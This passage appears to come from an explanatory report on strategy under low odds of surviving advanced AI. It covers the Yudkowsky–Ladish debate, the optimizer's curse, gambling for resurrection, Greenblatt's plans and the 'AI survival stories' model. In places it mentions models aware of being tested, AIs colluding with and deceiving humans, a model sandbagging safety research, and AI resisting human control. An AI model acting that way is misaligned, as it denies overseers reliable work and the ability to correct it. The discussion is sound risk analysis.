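They can also be a good short-term guide if much more progress is coming. Suppose the estimates of 0.1% and 50% leave out later work that will add eight bits in either world. That work alone would raise the chances to 20% and 99.6%. The project for the hard world would then raise the 20% to 51%, while the other would add only about 0.1 points to the 99.6%, so the project for the hard world would now add more probability as well. But a person who expected that later work should have included it in the original estimates, and someone whose 0.1% already takes everything into account can't also count on eight more bits.

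### When many people choose at once

These comparisons treat everyone else's effort as fixed, but other people are choosing too. If they all reason alike, they may all pick the same out. Suppose 30 people can work on two independent outs with diminishing returns:

| People working on it | Chance that out A succeeds | Chance that out B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 4% |
| 20 | 9% | 6% |
| 30 | 10.5% | 7% |

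Anyone who looks at the first row will choose A. If all 30 people do, the chance of success is 10.5%, but if ten of them move to B, the chance that at least one out succeeds rises to 12.6%. People who choose in turn and can see where the others have gone will reach the better division without a leader, but people who choose at the same time may not.

For this reason, 80,000 Hours recommends that a large group plan its work as a portfolio. Its members should first ask how the group should divide its people between problems, and how the current division should change. Each person should then ask where they have the greatest advantage over the others. Someone slightly better at A than at B may still be most useful on B if everyone else is much better at A than at B.

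Spreading effort across outs is a mistake when returns are increasing. If each out needs at least 20 people to have any chance, putting ten on each of three outs will achieve nothing. The group should first put enough people on one out to pass its threshold. Independent people find this hard to arrange, because the first to join gains nothing unless others follow. The same difficulty arises in the earlier example of three improvements that each multiply the odds by ten. Someone deciding alone can add 0.9 percentage points to the chance of winning, while a funder who can pay for all three can add almost 50.

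Other people's choices are also evidence of which outs are worth pursuing. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* considers well-informed donors who share the same values. They will move money to whatever does the most good per dollar until every cause they fund is equally good at the margin. The size of a cause's budget then doesn't indicate how much good another dollar would do, and the causes without any money are the ones they judged to be worse. Real donors are less consistent, so the essay recommends looking for causes that others neglect for reasons unrelated to impact, such as caring less about the people who would benefit. Likewise, an out that nobody is working on may have been overlooked, or several competent people may have already examined it and given up.

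Because uncoordinated groups may work at cross-purposes, the basic measure should include a group's effect on everyone else's chances as well as its own. Suppose existing efforts have a combined 20% chance of success. A new group has a plan with an independent 2% chance, but trying it would lower the others' chance to 16%. The total chance would fall to 17.7%, though the new group would think it was adding two points.

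Another commenter on Ladish's post explains how such collisions arise. People adopt a plan that makes sense only under some assumption, and if the assumption is false, the plan tends to damage the remaining opportunities. When groups commit to different assumptions, most of which may be false, the damage adds up. The commenter reads Yudkowsky as preferring work that does no harm if its assumptions fail and that others could use if an unexpected chance appeared.

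A third commenter on the same post advised people to avoid anything questionable or complicated and to volunteer for one of the many existing projects. Following this advice makes collisions less likely, but if everyone did so, they would all work on outs that somebody had already found.

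## Avoiding wishful assumptions and harmful gambles

The sure-thing argument lets people ignore only those states in which their choice makes no difference. The Magic player preparing for End Hostilities could ignore games without the card because that player had first established that they were all losses. People with one favourite scheme and little other hope can be tempted to misuse the advice about outs by arguing that everyone is lost anyway if the scheme can't work, so they should act as if it will. But they have usually shown only that their own scheme fails if its assumption is false, and some other plan might then succeed.

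Acting on an out is also no reason to believe it will work. A player with a 10% chance of drawing End Hostilities can prepare for it and still refuse an even-money bet that the card will come. Someone who starts to believe a scheme will work carries that belief into other decisions, such as whether to hold money in reserve or keep looking for other outs.

Ladish was replying to an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky had already answered the argument. Yudkowsky's most basic objection is that people who plan around an assumption they know is probably false have stopped dealing with the real world. He also denies that most of the hope lies in someone's scheme working. If humanity survives advanced AI, he expects it to be through luck that nobody predicted, which people could use because they had kept working on the real problem. He doesn't expect such luck, remarking that when engineers are fundamentally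 wrong about a rocket, it usually explodes earlier than they feared.

Nobody can check his guess about how success would look, but it is reasonable unless a scheme's assumption is fairly likely. A scheme depends on one particular assumption, while people who are well prepared in general can use many different lucky breaks.

### How assumptions pile up

Yudkowsky next replies that people rarely stop at one comfortable improbability. When they meet another unwelcome possibility, they decide they are doomed if it is true, so they assume it is false as well. Suppose each assumption has an independent 30% chance of being true.

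| Assumptions made | Chance that all of them are true |
|---|---|
| One | 30% |
| Two | 9% |
| Three | 2.7% |
| Four | 0.81% |
| Five | 0.24% |

Suppose also that the scheme is certain to succeed if all its assumptions are true, and that ordinary work, which needs none of them, has a 2% chance of success. The scheme is still slightly more likely to succeed than ordinary work if it depends on three assumptions, but less than half as likely if it depends on four, even though the fourth is no less plausible than the first.

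If the assumptions are related, the chance that all of them are true is the product of each one's probability given that the earlier ones are true. For example, if the first of five assumptions has a 30% chance, and each of the other four has a 60% chance once the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is about 3.9%. A long list of assumptions therefore doesn't always rule out a plan, but people have to write the list down to find out whether it does.

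Yudkowsky says that if there were a good expected-value argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it only once in a lifetime. A commenter on Ladish's post remembered Yudkowsky making a similar remark and found it plausible but philosophically confusing.

The sure-thing argument sets no such limit. Suppose a poker player holds two hearts, only one of the first three shared cards is a heart, and nothing but a flush can win. Both remaining cards must be hearts, which has a 4.2% chance, and the player should play for that. Two assumptions are fine here because the player knows that every other result loses and can calculate the joint probability. By the same reasoning, a single assumption with a 0.1% chance can be a worse basis for a plan than two with a 90% chance each.

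The limit makes more sense as a precaution for people who can't count their outs. Each new assumption may look justified because acting on the previous ones has used up the alternatives. Someone who has spent all their money on a scheme may be correct that they have lost unless the next assumption is also true. They may then be right to continue, even if starting the scheme was a mistake.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that if it is reasonable to take one "one-off" risk of ruin, it is also reasonable to take the next. A person who takes a one-in-10,000 risk of ruin 10,000 times has a 63% chance of being ruined. The paper concludes that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. That advice is for people who can choose safety, and gives little guidance to someone who is heading for ruin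 anyway. But the point about repetition still applies to them, because they too can call each new gamble an exception.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Even a plan with no hidden assumptions is probably less promising than it looks if someone picked it from a long list. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that this happens even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. The option with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to have been overestimated.

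Suppose a group has ten schemes, each with a true 1% chance of success. The group's estimate for each scheme has an 80% chance of being 0.5% and a 20% chance of being 3%, so it averages 1%. The group chooses the scheme with the highest estimate.

| Schemes considered | Average estimate for the chosen scheme | Its true chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 1% |
| 30 | 3.0% | 1% |

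The longer the group searches, the better its favourite scheme looks, even though all the schemes are equally good. If a well-understood project has a 2% chance of success, the group will usually abandon it for a scheme with a 1% chance. This matters for anyone who follows Ladish's advice to spend most of their time looking for outs.

Smith and Winkler measured the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the chosen option to fall short of its estimate, for three options whose estimates had errors with a standard deviation of one unit. If the three are equally good, the chosen one falls short by 0.85 units on average. The shortfall shrinks when the true values are further apart, because better options are easier to recognise. With true values one unit apart, people choose the best option 73% of the time, but the average shortfall is still 0.54 units. The original paper gave 0.22 because of an error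 in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. Long shots are especially exposed to the curse, because their true chances are all close to zero and the errors in estimating them can easily be several times as large.

Their remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to combine each estimate with what is known about similar options. Suppose one scheme in 20 is sound and has a 10% chance of success, while the other 19 have none. Reviewers approve 80% of the sound schemes and 10% of the hopeless ones. An approved scheme is then sound 30% of the time, so its chance of success is about 3% rather than 10%. The review is still useful, since a scheme picked at random has only a 0.5% chance. But if only one scheme in 200 is sound, an approved one has a 0.4% chance.

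People often don't know how common sound schemes are. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, describes a paper published a year after Smith and Winkler's that also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In this method, the analyst uses all the options to estimate what is typical and then moves each individual estimate towards it.

Yudkowsky makes a much larger correction. He says that in a complicated and untested field such as AI alignment, a plan that seems certain to work, even to him, might have a 50% chance, and one that seems to have a 40% chance has none. The optimizer's curse supports the direction of this correction but not its size. In the example, an estimate would fall almost to zero only if sound schemes were extremely rare or the reviewers could barely recognise them. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is like that, but he gives no record of past estimates and results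 that could be used to calculate the size of the correction.

### Gambles that destroy other outs

Yudkowsky argues that hopeless schemes are usually harmful, partly because the people who invent them have learned to dismiss objections by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise. At the very least, these schemes take money and people away from better work.

Suppose a plan depends on an assumption with a 2% chance of being true. If it is true, the plan is certain to work. If it is false, the plan ruins the 5% chance of winning that would otherwise have remained.

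| | Assumption true (2% of cases) | Assumption false (98% of cases) | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the plan | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| With the plan | 100% | 0% | 2% |

The plan lowers the chance of success from 5% to 2%, but someone who considers only the cases in which the assumption is true will think it raises the chance to 100%. The plan would break even if it destroyed about 39% of the remaining chance in the cases where the assumption is false, and it would be worthwhile if it destroyed less. But if optimism has led the planners to put the assumption's probability at 2% when it is really 0.5%, the break-even point falls to about 10%.

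Planners can make these calculations only if they know about the 5%. A commenter on Ladish's post pointed out that planners who never ask whether someone else has found, or will find, an approach they missed are implicitly assuming that no one has or will. The commenter's example was a plan to buy more time for AI safety research. Such a plan could have very bad side effects and still look rational to someone who thought there was no other way.

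Germany's submarine campaign in the First World War shows how a gamble can rest on a wishful assumption. On 9 January 1917, German leaders decided to let their submarines sink ships around Britain without warning, including neutral ones, although they knew this might bring the United States into the war. According to Gay's *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (2026), the navy had estimated that the campaign would force Britain out within months. For several months the submarines sank ships at or above the promised rate, but the navy was wrong to assume that these losses would make Britain give up. Britain moved its merchant ships into protected convoys and kept fighting, and the United States entered the war on 6 April.

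As Gay notes, German leaders couldn't have known in January that Russia was about to fall into revolution or that French troops would mutiny. Both events weakened Germany's enemies within months. Nobody can say whether waiting would have won Germany a tolerable peace, but it had brought a powerful new enemy into the war just as unforeseen outs were appearing.

The decision also rested on the argument that opened this section. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) describes how Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg asked where Germany would stand if the admirals were mistaken. The Admiralty replied by asking where he expected to be in the autumn if Germany had made no proper use of its submarines and had to beg for peace. This was a fair question, but it didn't answer his. Bethmann Hollweg needed to compare Germany's chances with and without the campaign, and how bad defeat would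 be in each case.

Rash plans do disproportionate harm because it is much easier to cause great damage than to solve a hard problem. A commenter who made this point to Ladish expected his post to push most readers in a good direction, but worried that it would push a few in a harmful one. If each good plan raises the chance of success by 0.01 percentage points and each destructive plan lowers it by 1 point, the post has to inspire more than 100 good plans for every destructive one to do more good than harm.

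Ladish accepted the concern but replied that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly. He mentioned Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The example is only partly reassuring, because the sect fell far short of its aims but still killed more than a dozen people.

### Gambling for resurrection

Sometimes the person who chooses a gamble would be hardly worse off if it failed, because other people would bear most of the loss. Economists and political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. The standard example is a nearly bankrupt bank that makes a risky loan. If the borrower repays, the shareholders are saved. If the borrower defaults, the shareholders lose little more than they were about to lose anyway, and creditors or taxpayers cover the rest.

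*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) gives a numerical example. An agent can take a guaranteed gain of 1 or toss a coin to win or lose 10. The toss is worth 0 on average, so the agent should take the 1. But if someone else covers the losses, the toss is worth 5 on average to the agent, so the agent will choose it.

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied the idea to foreign interventions. In their model, voters know less than the head of state about the intervention, and the way they respond gives some leaders a reason to take risks. Goemans and Fey show that secrecy isn't necessary. In their model, a leader stays in office if at least half of a group of supporters remain loyal, and each is more likely to do so if the country does better in the war.

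Suppose a leader has 200 supporters, and each one's chance of remaining loyal equals the share of the disputed gains that the country wins. If the leader accepts a guaranteed 40%, the chance of keeping office is less than 1%. A gamble equally likely to end at 20% or 60% raises that chance to about 50%, although the country still gets 40% on average. The leader's chance would be almost the same with a gamble equally likely to end at 10% or 60%, which is worse for the country.

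This is bold play for the leader, whose payoff is all-or-nothing, but a worse defeat still does more harm to the country. The hockey coaches who wait too long to pull their goalies have the opposite incentive.

Goemans and Fey argue that German leaders in 1917 were in this position. Germany's ruling class feared that a peace without territory or payments from its enemies would lead to revolution, and was unwilling to share power through political reform. British leaders expected to win and could also offer more people the vote. The German military knew the risk it was taking. On 8 January, Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg recorded that he and the other commanders expected war with America.

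Goemans and Fey deliberately chose a case that fits their argument, and they say it can't replace a test on many wars. The gamble also has another possible explanation. General Erich Ludendorff thought Germany would lose a long war, so the leaders may have gambled partly because they believed the country itself had no better chance. Gay warns that much of the evidence comes from memoirs written after the defeat, when their writers had reasons to defend themselves.

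*Gambling for Re-election* (Langtry, Potrafke and colleagues, 2024) examined whether politicians who are more likely to lose their seats prefer a riskier leader. In 2021, members of parliament from Germany's centre-right parties signed a letter supporting one of two candidates to lead them into the national election. The signatures were secret, but Langtry and colleagues obtained the names. A member whose chance of re-election was 10 percentage points lower was 2.9 percentage points more likely to support the riskier candidate. This pattern appeared only among members who were running again, as would be expected if they were gambling to keep their seats. The results were similar when the researchers used members' margins in the previous election. The effect is modest and comes from one contest.

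Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Electoral Confidence, Overconfidence, and Risky Behavior*, argue for another explanation, that politicians who overestimate their chances of re-election are more willing to take risks. The two explanations could both be true, but a leader who gambles because others will bear the losses needs supervision, while an overconfident one needs better estimates.

Banks provide the largest body of evidence, and much of it goes against the theory. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (*Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, 2019) studied American commercial banks from 1985 to 1994 and from 2005 to 2014. They counted a bank as distressed if it was in the bottom tenth for both capital and a measure of how easily losses could wipe that capital out. Over the next year, distressed banks on average took less risk. They lent less, cut dividends, closed branches and raised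 new capital.

Other studies that Ben-David and colleagues review have mixed findings. Icelandic banks refinanced loans to their owners and other large borrowers after the financial turmoil of August 2007, which looks like gambling. Among Italian banks whose profits had collapsed, about a third recovered, and those were the banks that cut credit to their riskiest borrowers.

Managers of a failing bank may hold back from gambling to protect their reputations, or because depositors could withdraw their money. Regulators can also step in, though American banks behaved much the same before and after Congress tightened the rules in 1991. *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020), a later version of the study, limits its conclusion to what happens on average. A few banks could still have gambled heavily, and a few may be enough to cause a crisis.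 People in a desperate position do have an incentive to gamble, but they often resist it when others are watching and can intervene.

### Violence and deception

Yudkowsky and Ladish disagree about the best slogan, but both reject violence and other serious wrongdoing as ways to save humanity from AI. Yudkowsky's main practical reason is that such acts wouldn't work. He thinks people who propose them count the intended benefit and overlook most of the other consequences. He compares this to robbing a bank to help the poor. Someone who thinks only of the grateful recipients ignores the chance of getting caught, the damage to trust, and what would happen if everyone with a good cause did the same. He also says he won't give up his ethics only to fail anyway.

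Yudkowsky rejects deception for a related reason, even when it means exaggerating how much hope there is so that supporters stay calm and keep giving money. He argues that if good people lie, nobody can rely on what they say, and they can no longer coordinate even with one another. If a real opening then appeared, the group would have to persuade people to act quickly after misleading them about their situation.

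Suppose a group has a 5% chance of finding an opening and, if it finds one, a 50% chance of persuading others to act on it. Its overall chance of success is 2.5%. By lying to donors, it could raise enough money to increase its chance of finding an opening to 6%. If nobody discovers the lie, the overall chance rises to 3%. If someone does, and the chance of persuading others drops to 10%, the overall chance falls to 0.6%. The lie reduces the group's chance of success if the risk of discovery is more than about 21%.

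So the practical argument against lying depends on the numbers, and a group that badly wants the money is likely to underestimate its risk of being caught. That is a reason to follow a firm rule against lying rather than recalculate each time. The calculation also omits the harm to the people deceived, just as a calculation about violence would omit the harm to its victims. Many people would consider those harms decisive whatever the odds.

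Ladish agreed with everything Yudkowsky had written about unethical acts. He wrote that playing to one's outs does not give anyone "license to execute bad plans". He was frustrated that readers expected more, which he compared to having to tell people who stand up to bullies not to murder the bullies.

Several readers thought this was not enough. One found the answer vague and not reassuring, and thought the phrase encouraged both extreme strategies and comfortable but improbable assumptions. Another said people would misread the phrase however carefully Ladish drew the distinction. A third thought Yudkowsky's version better discouraged people from breaking ethical rules or deceiving themselves. But this reader also thought that many people who had already absorbed his warning would do better work by thinking about outs day to day.

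Ladish replied that Yudkowsky's warnings also have a downside. A leading alignment researcher had told him that constantly hearing that every plan would fail had hurt their motivation. Ladish was very confident that "dying with dignity" was a bad frame for himself, but much less sure that his own phrase would suit people in general. Both sides had only personal impressions of how readers would react. The critics had good reason to ask for a stronger warning than Ladish gave, since a few violent people can do more harm than many discouraged ones.

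### Warning signs

People attached to a plan are poor judges of whether they are being wishful. It is easier for them to look for specific signs of wishful thinking, preferably with help from someone who has no stake in the plan.

| Warning sign | How to check |
|---|---|
| Supporters have said "otherwise we're lost anyway" more than once | List every assumption, estimate each one's chance given the earlier ones, and multiply |
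| The plan was the most promising of many | Count the rejected ideas, and find out how often similar plans have worked |
| Supporters answer questions about failure by describing how bad the alternatives are | Write down what position everyone would be in after the plan failed, and which outs would be gone |
| The people choosing the plan have little left to lose | List who would bear the cost of failure, and ask some of them |
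| The plan works only if other people don't find out about it | Estimate its chance of success if they do |
| Supporters treat every setback as a reason to commit more | Agree in advance on a result and a date that would make them stop |
| The first step is irreversible | Look for a smaller test that leaves the other outs open |

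## Judging whether humanity's position calls for this approach

Estimates of humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI range from almost zero to more than 90%. Someone who believes the lowest estimates has good reason to look for outs and distrust small gains, while someone who puts the chance near 50% should expect ordinary improvements to matter a great deal.

### The argument over "dignity"

In a post of 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky put humanity at the flat bottom of the logistic success curve. MIRI had not solved alignment, and he expected every other approach to fail too. He thought research on reading an AI's internal workings, for example, would at best let someone warn a company's managers that their system might be planning to deceive them. The managers would carry on because the warning would be uncertain and rivals would be close behind. If they did stop, another company would build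 the fatal system perhaps a year later.

Doubling humanity's chance of survival is poor motivation if the chance still rounds to zero, so Yudkowsky suggested that people aim to help humanity "die with dignity". He measured dignity in log odds of survival, with one point for each doubling of the odds, which gives people something they can achieve now. Only work that improves the odds of survival earns dignity, so it is not a consolation prize.

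The curve also affected how hard he worked. He wrote that he had pushed himself to the point of burning out when he thought the chance was around 50%, where effort counts most, and that he was now taking time off. That is sensible if his estimate is right, but if it is much too low, he is resting when his work would be most useful.

Ladish called the two strategies identical and objected only to the attitude behind "dying with dignity." The phrase usually describes terminally ill patients who stop fighting, and he found it depressing. He preferred to think of a Magic player who knows they will probably lose but keeps looking for a way to win until the game is over.

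One reader suspected Ladish of putting off an emotional reckoning. Another valued dignity as a way to compare seemingly hopeless plans, provided it meant acting sanely and caring about the result rather than keeping quiet. A reader closer to Ladish's view had gone through a period of mourning in 2017 and considered it important, but didn't want that mood while working each day. Someone else sensibly suggested asking which phrase suits which person.

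None of this establishes how bad humanity's position is. Ladish argued from Yudkowsky's estimate without defending it. One participant who favoured talking about outs admitted that they didn't know of any, only of some things that outs might require.

### Whether luck could be enough

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, challenged the estimate itself in 2023. He gave humanity a more than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries.

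In his account, people would need luck at two stages. First, AI systems of roughly human ability might turn out easy to align, since they learn human concepts from human writing and might readily learn to do what their supervisors want. Companies also have commercial reasons to take simple precautions, such as training some AIs to find faults in others. Second, people would have to stop anyone from releasing more dangerous systems. Large numbers of safe AIs could help by finding a cheap alignment method, demonstrating the danger clearly enough for governments to act, or making computers much harder to attack.

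Karnofsky considered three main objections: AI could surpass human ability before anyone had made use of safer systems, even human-level AI might have dangerous ambitions, and a few misaligned AIs might do fatal damage despite being outnumbered. He thought each was less than 50% likely to be right, but that alone doesn't make success likely. If each were independently 40% likely to be right and any one were fatal, humanity would have about a 22% chance of success, which is still well above zero.

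Karnofsky concluded that every bit of alignment research, security work and monitoring helps, and so do less glamorous things such as a good reputation with regulators. People who think only a miracle can save humanity tend to value only buying time and finding brilliant researchers. He suspected that some of them held this view partly because they disliked the other work. His suspicion doesn't prove anything about the odds, but it is the reverse of the warning about comfortable improbabilities, since despair can be convenient too.

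One of his reasons for hope has since weakened. The best models of early 2023 had learned mostly by predicting text. They had been trained with little reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its results. He thought this was favourable but expected the situation to get worse, and developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning.

### How the odds depend on political will

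Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes five situations in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. He makes the estimate depend on how much governments and companies are willing to do.

| Plan | Willingness to act | Time or effort available for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About ten years of slow, controlled development |
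| B | The US government secures a lead | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company uses its own lead | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company cares, with little support | A limited share of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody makes an effort | Almost none |

Greenblatt estimates that takeover risk rises from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. If avoiding takeover counts as success, the odds of success are about 13 to 1 under Plan A and 1 to 3 under Plan E, a difference of more than five bits in log-odds.

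Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, after weighing how likely each situation is and how much risk it leaves. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose Plan A's conditions have a 5% chance of arising and Plan D's have a 40% chance. Research that cuts the risk by two percentage points under Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.1 points, while the same cut under Plan D lowers it by 0.8. However, moving the world from Plan E to Plan A would remove 68 points of risk, so even a campaign with a 1% chance of doing that would lower the expected risk by 0.68 points. He says the priority under Plan E is to increase political will.

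Plan C depends heavily on who is ahead. According to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* (2026), it assumes that a responsible company leads and that its managers would accept large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. That assumption needs as much scrutiny as any other condition a plan depends on.

The same piece of work has very different value at these different estimates:

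| Estimated chance of success | Gain from doubling the odds, in percentage points | Work the estimate favours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, to illustrate Yudkowsky's view | 0.1 | The hardest parts of alignment, and readiness for unexpected luck |
| 10%, the bottom of Karnofsky's range | 8 | Many ordinary improvements in research, security and policy |
| 25%, Greenblatt's Plan E | 15 | Winning support for safety measures |
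| 93%, Greenblatt's Plan A | 3 | Using the long delay for careful research |

### Taking stock in 2026

In April 2026 a series of posts asked whether the AI safety community had passed the point after which disaster was both likely and beyond its control. *Have we already lost?* (2026) begins with the plan that many in the field had followed since 2024. The plan was to buy time, mainly through companies' voluntary promises to pause if tests revealed dangerous abilities, then use powerful but still manageable AI systems to produce useful research, and finally turn that research into technical and political solutions. The last step received the least attention.

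A commenter rightly objected that losing control is a poor definition of having lost, because people outside the community might still steer events. In this report's terms, humanity has lost only if no open states remain for anyone, and a high chance of disaster doesn't show that none remain.

The second post, *Have we already lost?*, gives reasons for pessimism. Most companies' promises were weaker than hoped, and Anthropic had loosened its own. AI was improving quickly, ambitious research programmes had mostly not succeeded, and the US administration opposed "AI safety" by name. The post also argues that the field had committed too much of its talent to Anthropic, though commenters replied that many independent groups remained.

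The third, *Have we already lost?*, explains why the answer was still no. Almost nobody wants to die, the American public distrusts AI, and simple alignment methods had worked on more capable models than some people expected. In particular, nobody had seen models pursue coherent goals of their own or deliberately sabotage work inside AI companies.

That last reason is weaker than it looks. The post concedes that models are increasingly aware of being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring, and that current methods may not work on future models. A commenter doubted that the lack of scheming was good news, arguing that if models had schemed early, while they were less capable, Anthropic could have published the evidence and made a stronger case for slowing down. In 2026 the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel and Greenblatt also discussed recent incidents of AIs colluding and deceiving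 humans.

Hidden failures would be especially damaging to the 2024 plan, because it relies on AI to do safety research. A model that did this research badly on purpose, without saying so, could waste much of the time the plan had gained. If the people checking its work couldn't tell, they might also trust a safety method that didn't work.

### Four possible outs

Arguments about humanity's total chance of survival are easier to check when people say how it might survive. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from a two-step argument for disaster: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. In each of the paper's four "survival stories", one of those steps fails. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, notes that this reverses the usual approach, which assumes that humanity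 survives and asks what could go wrong. Asking how humanity could survive is the same method as working backward from the won position.

| Out | How humanity survives | What it asks of people |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Building extremely powerful AI proves too hard | Little, beyond limiting everyday harms |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Turning accidents into support for a ban |
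| Alignment | Powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy humanity | Alignment research, and good treatment of AI systems |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous AI | Better tools for monitoring and shutdown |

**Technical plateau.** A technical obstacle to AI progress would have to last for thousands of years, the period that Cappelen and colleagues consider. It would also have to block more than superintelligence, because millions of AIs with human-level ability might be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the armed forces. Using AI to improve AI makes such an obstacle less likely. The second post of *Have we already lost?* cites a March 2025 graph from the AI evaluator METR that showed exponential growth in the length of the tasks AI could complete. The trend held or accelerated over the following year, which counts against an early plateau.

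**Cultural plateau.** A ban would need broad agreement about the danger and a way to keep any country or company from gaining by breaking it. Accidents might produce both. Small accidents are likely but persuade few people, and one large enough to persuade nearly everyone is much less likely. The accident would also have to be clearly the AI's fault, and the underlying problem hard to fix with a small change. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but more than a million road deaths a year have not ended driving. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026) describes how an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face made the danger feel real to one longtime reader of arguments about AI risk. Such changes of mind may help, but they fall far short of what a lasting worldwide ban requires.

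**Alignment.** This out could work even if AI were indifferent to humanity and spent its time on mathematics, for example. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that indifference would last, because AI would still compete with people for resources and resist their control, and companies would replace indifferent systems with more useful ones. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that they haven't shown that powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity. Countries, for example, have conflicting aims but rarely destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries are restrained partly by fear of retaliation, and that this fear may not restrain an AI far stronger than its opponents.

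**Oversight.** Small risks add up over time. If monitoring has a 0.1% chance of failing fatally each year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. AI could improve the monitoring, but new abilities may sometimes arrive before the defences against them. Success also encourages companies to build something more powerful.

These outs can interfere with one another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Without the disaster, nobody bans further research, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. Preventing an accident certainly saves lives, but its effect on a future ban is a guess. They want people to be ready to press for a ban after an accident or a near miss, and they say in their later replies that they don't support causing accidents.

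Grossi (2025) suggests in *What are the odds?* that an attempted ban on AI could cut funding for safety research without stopping AI. If powerful AI then arrived, people would have only outdated ways to control it.

### Testing the multiplication

Humanity is destroyed only if all four outs fail. If *t*, *c*, *a* and *o* are the chances that technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, each assuming that the ones before it have failed, then

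chance of destruction = (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

Cappelen and colleagues apply this to several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
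| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

These products are correct, but the preprint contains two errors elsewhere. Someone who gives each out a 5% to 25% chance of success should put the risk between 32% and 81%, but the preprint gives 24% to 81%. It also says that the strong optimist rates humanity's chance of survival 6,561 times as high as the pessimist does. In fact, the pessimist rates the chance of destruction 6,561 times as high as the optimist does. Their estimates of the chance of survival, 34% and 99.99%, differ by a factor of about three.

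Neither slip affects the main argument, which is that confidence about survival requires strong claims. To keep the risk down to 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% still has to believe that alignment or oversight has at least a 75% chance of working.

The formula also shows that when any one out is enough, adding a percentage point to the strongest out reduces the risk most, whereas a plan that needs every part gains most from work on its weakest part. For the alignment fan, raising alignment from 50% to 60% cuts the risk from 21.6% to 17.3%, while raising cultural plateau from 20% to 30% cuts it only to 18.9%. Working on the weaker out is still the better choice if it is much easier to improve.

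The hardest part is estimating each out's chance of working on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. Suppose there are four outs, and the world is equally likely to be easy, where each out has a 90% chance of working, or hard, where each has a 10% chance. Each out taken alone has a 50% chance, and treating the outs as independent gives a 6.25% risk that all four fail. The actual risk is about 33%, the average of 0.01% in the easy world and 65.6% in the hard one. Each failure makes the hard world more likely, which lowers the next out's chance below 50%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise the same question about alignment techniques, which may share weaknesses and so fail together.

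Grossi makes a related correction to the 6.25%. Some methods of oversight rely on aligned AI, so they are useless if alignment has failed. He therefore halves the chance of oversight to 25%, which raises the risk to 9.4%. Also excluding methods that rely on a ban raises it to 10.4%. But Cappelen and colleagues had already defined the 50% as the chance of oversight once alignment has failed. Grossi's correction is therefore right only if the person who estimated the 50% forgot that condition. Otherwise, it counts the condition twice.

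The list may also be incomplete. In their replies, Cappelen and colleagues accept the philosopher Leonard Dung's point that their method gives an upper limit on the risk if it leaves out ways to survive. They are happy to add a fifth story, in which many AIs exist and the aligned ones restrain the rest. They doubt that the limit is far too high, and compare their approach to listing the obvious reasons a friend might miss a party, which will rarely leave out the real one.

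Grossi doubts that anyone can quantify the missing stories, because nobody knows how many there are. Adding one unknown way to survive, with a 50% chance of working, halves the moderate optimist's risk to 3.1%. Adding four such ways lowers it to 0.4%. So the table is more useful for finding the source of a disagreement than for deciding whether the risk is 5% or 20%.

### Whether survival is all that counts

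Playing to one's outs suits situations where the payoff is all or nothing, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed treating existential risk as roughly that kind of situation. His rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He reasons that a lasting future could hold so much value that securing it matters more than almost anything else.

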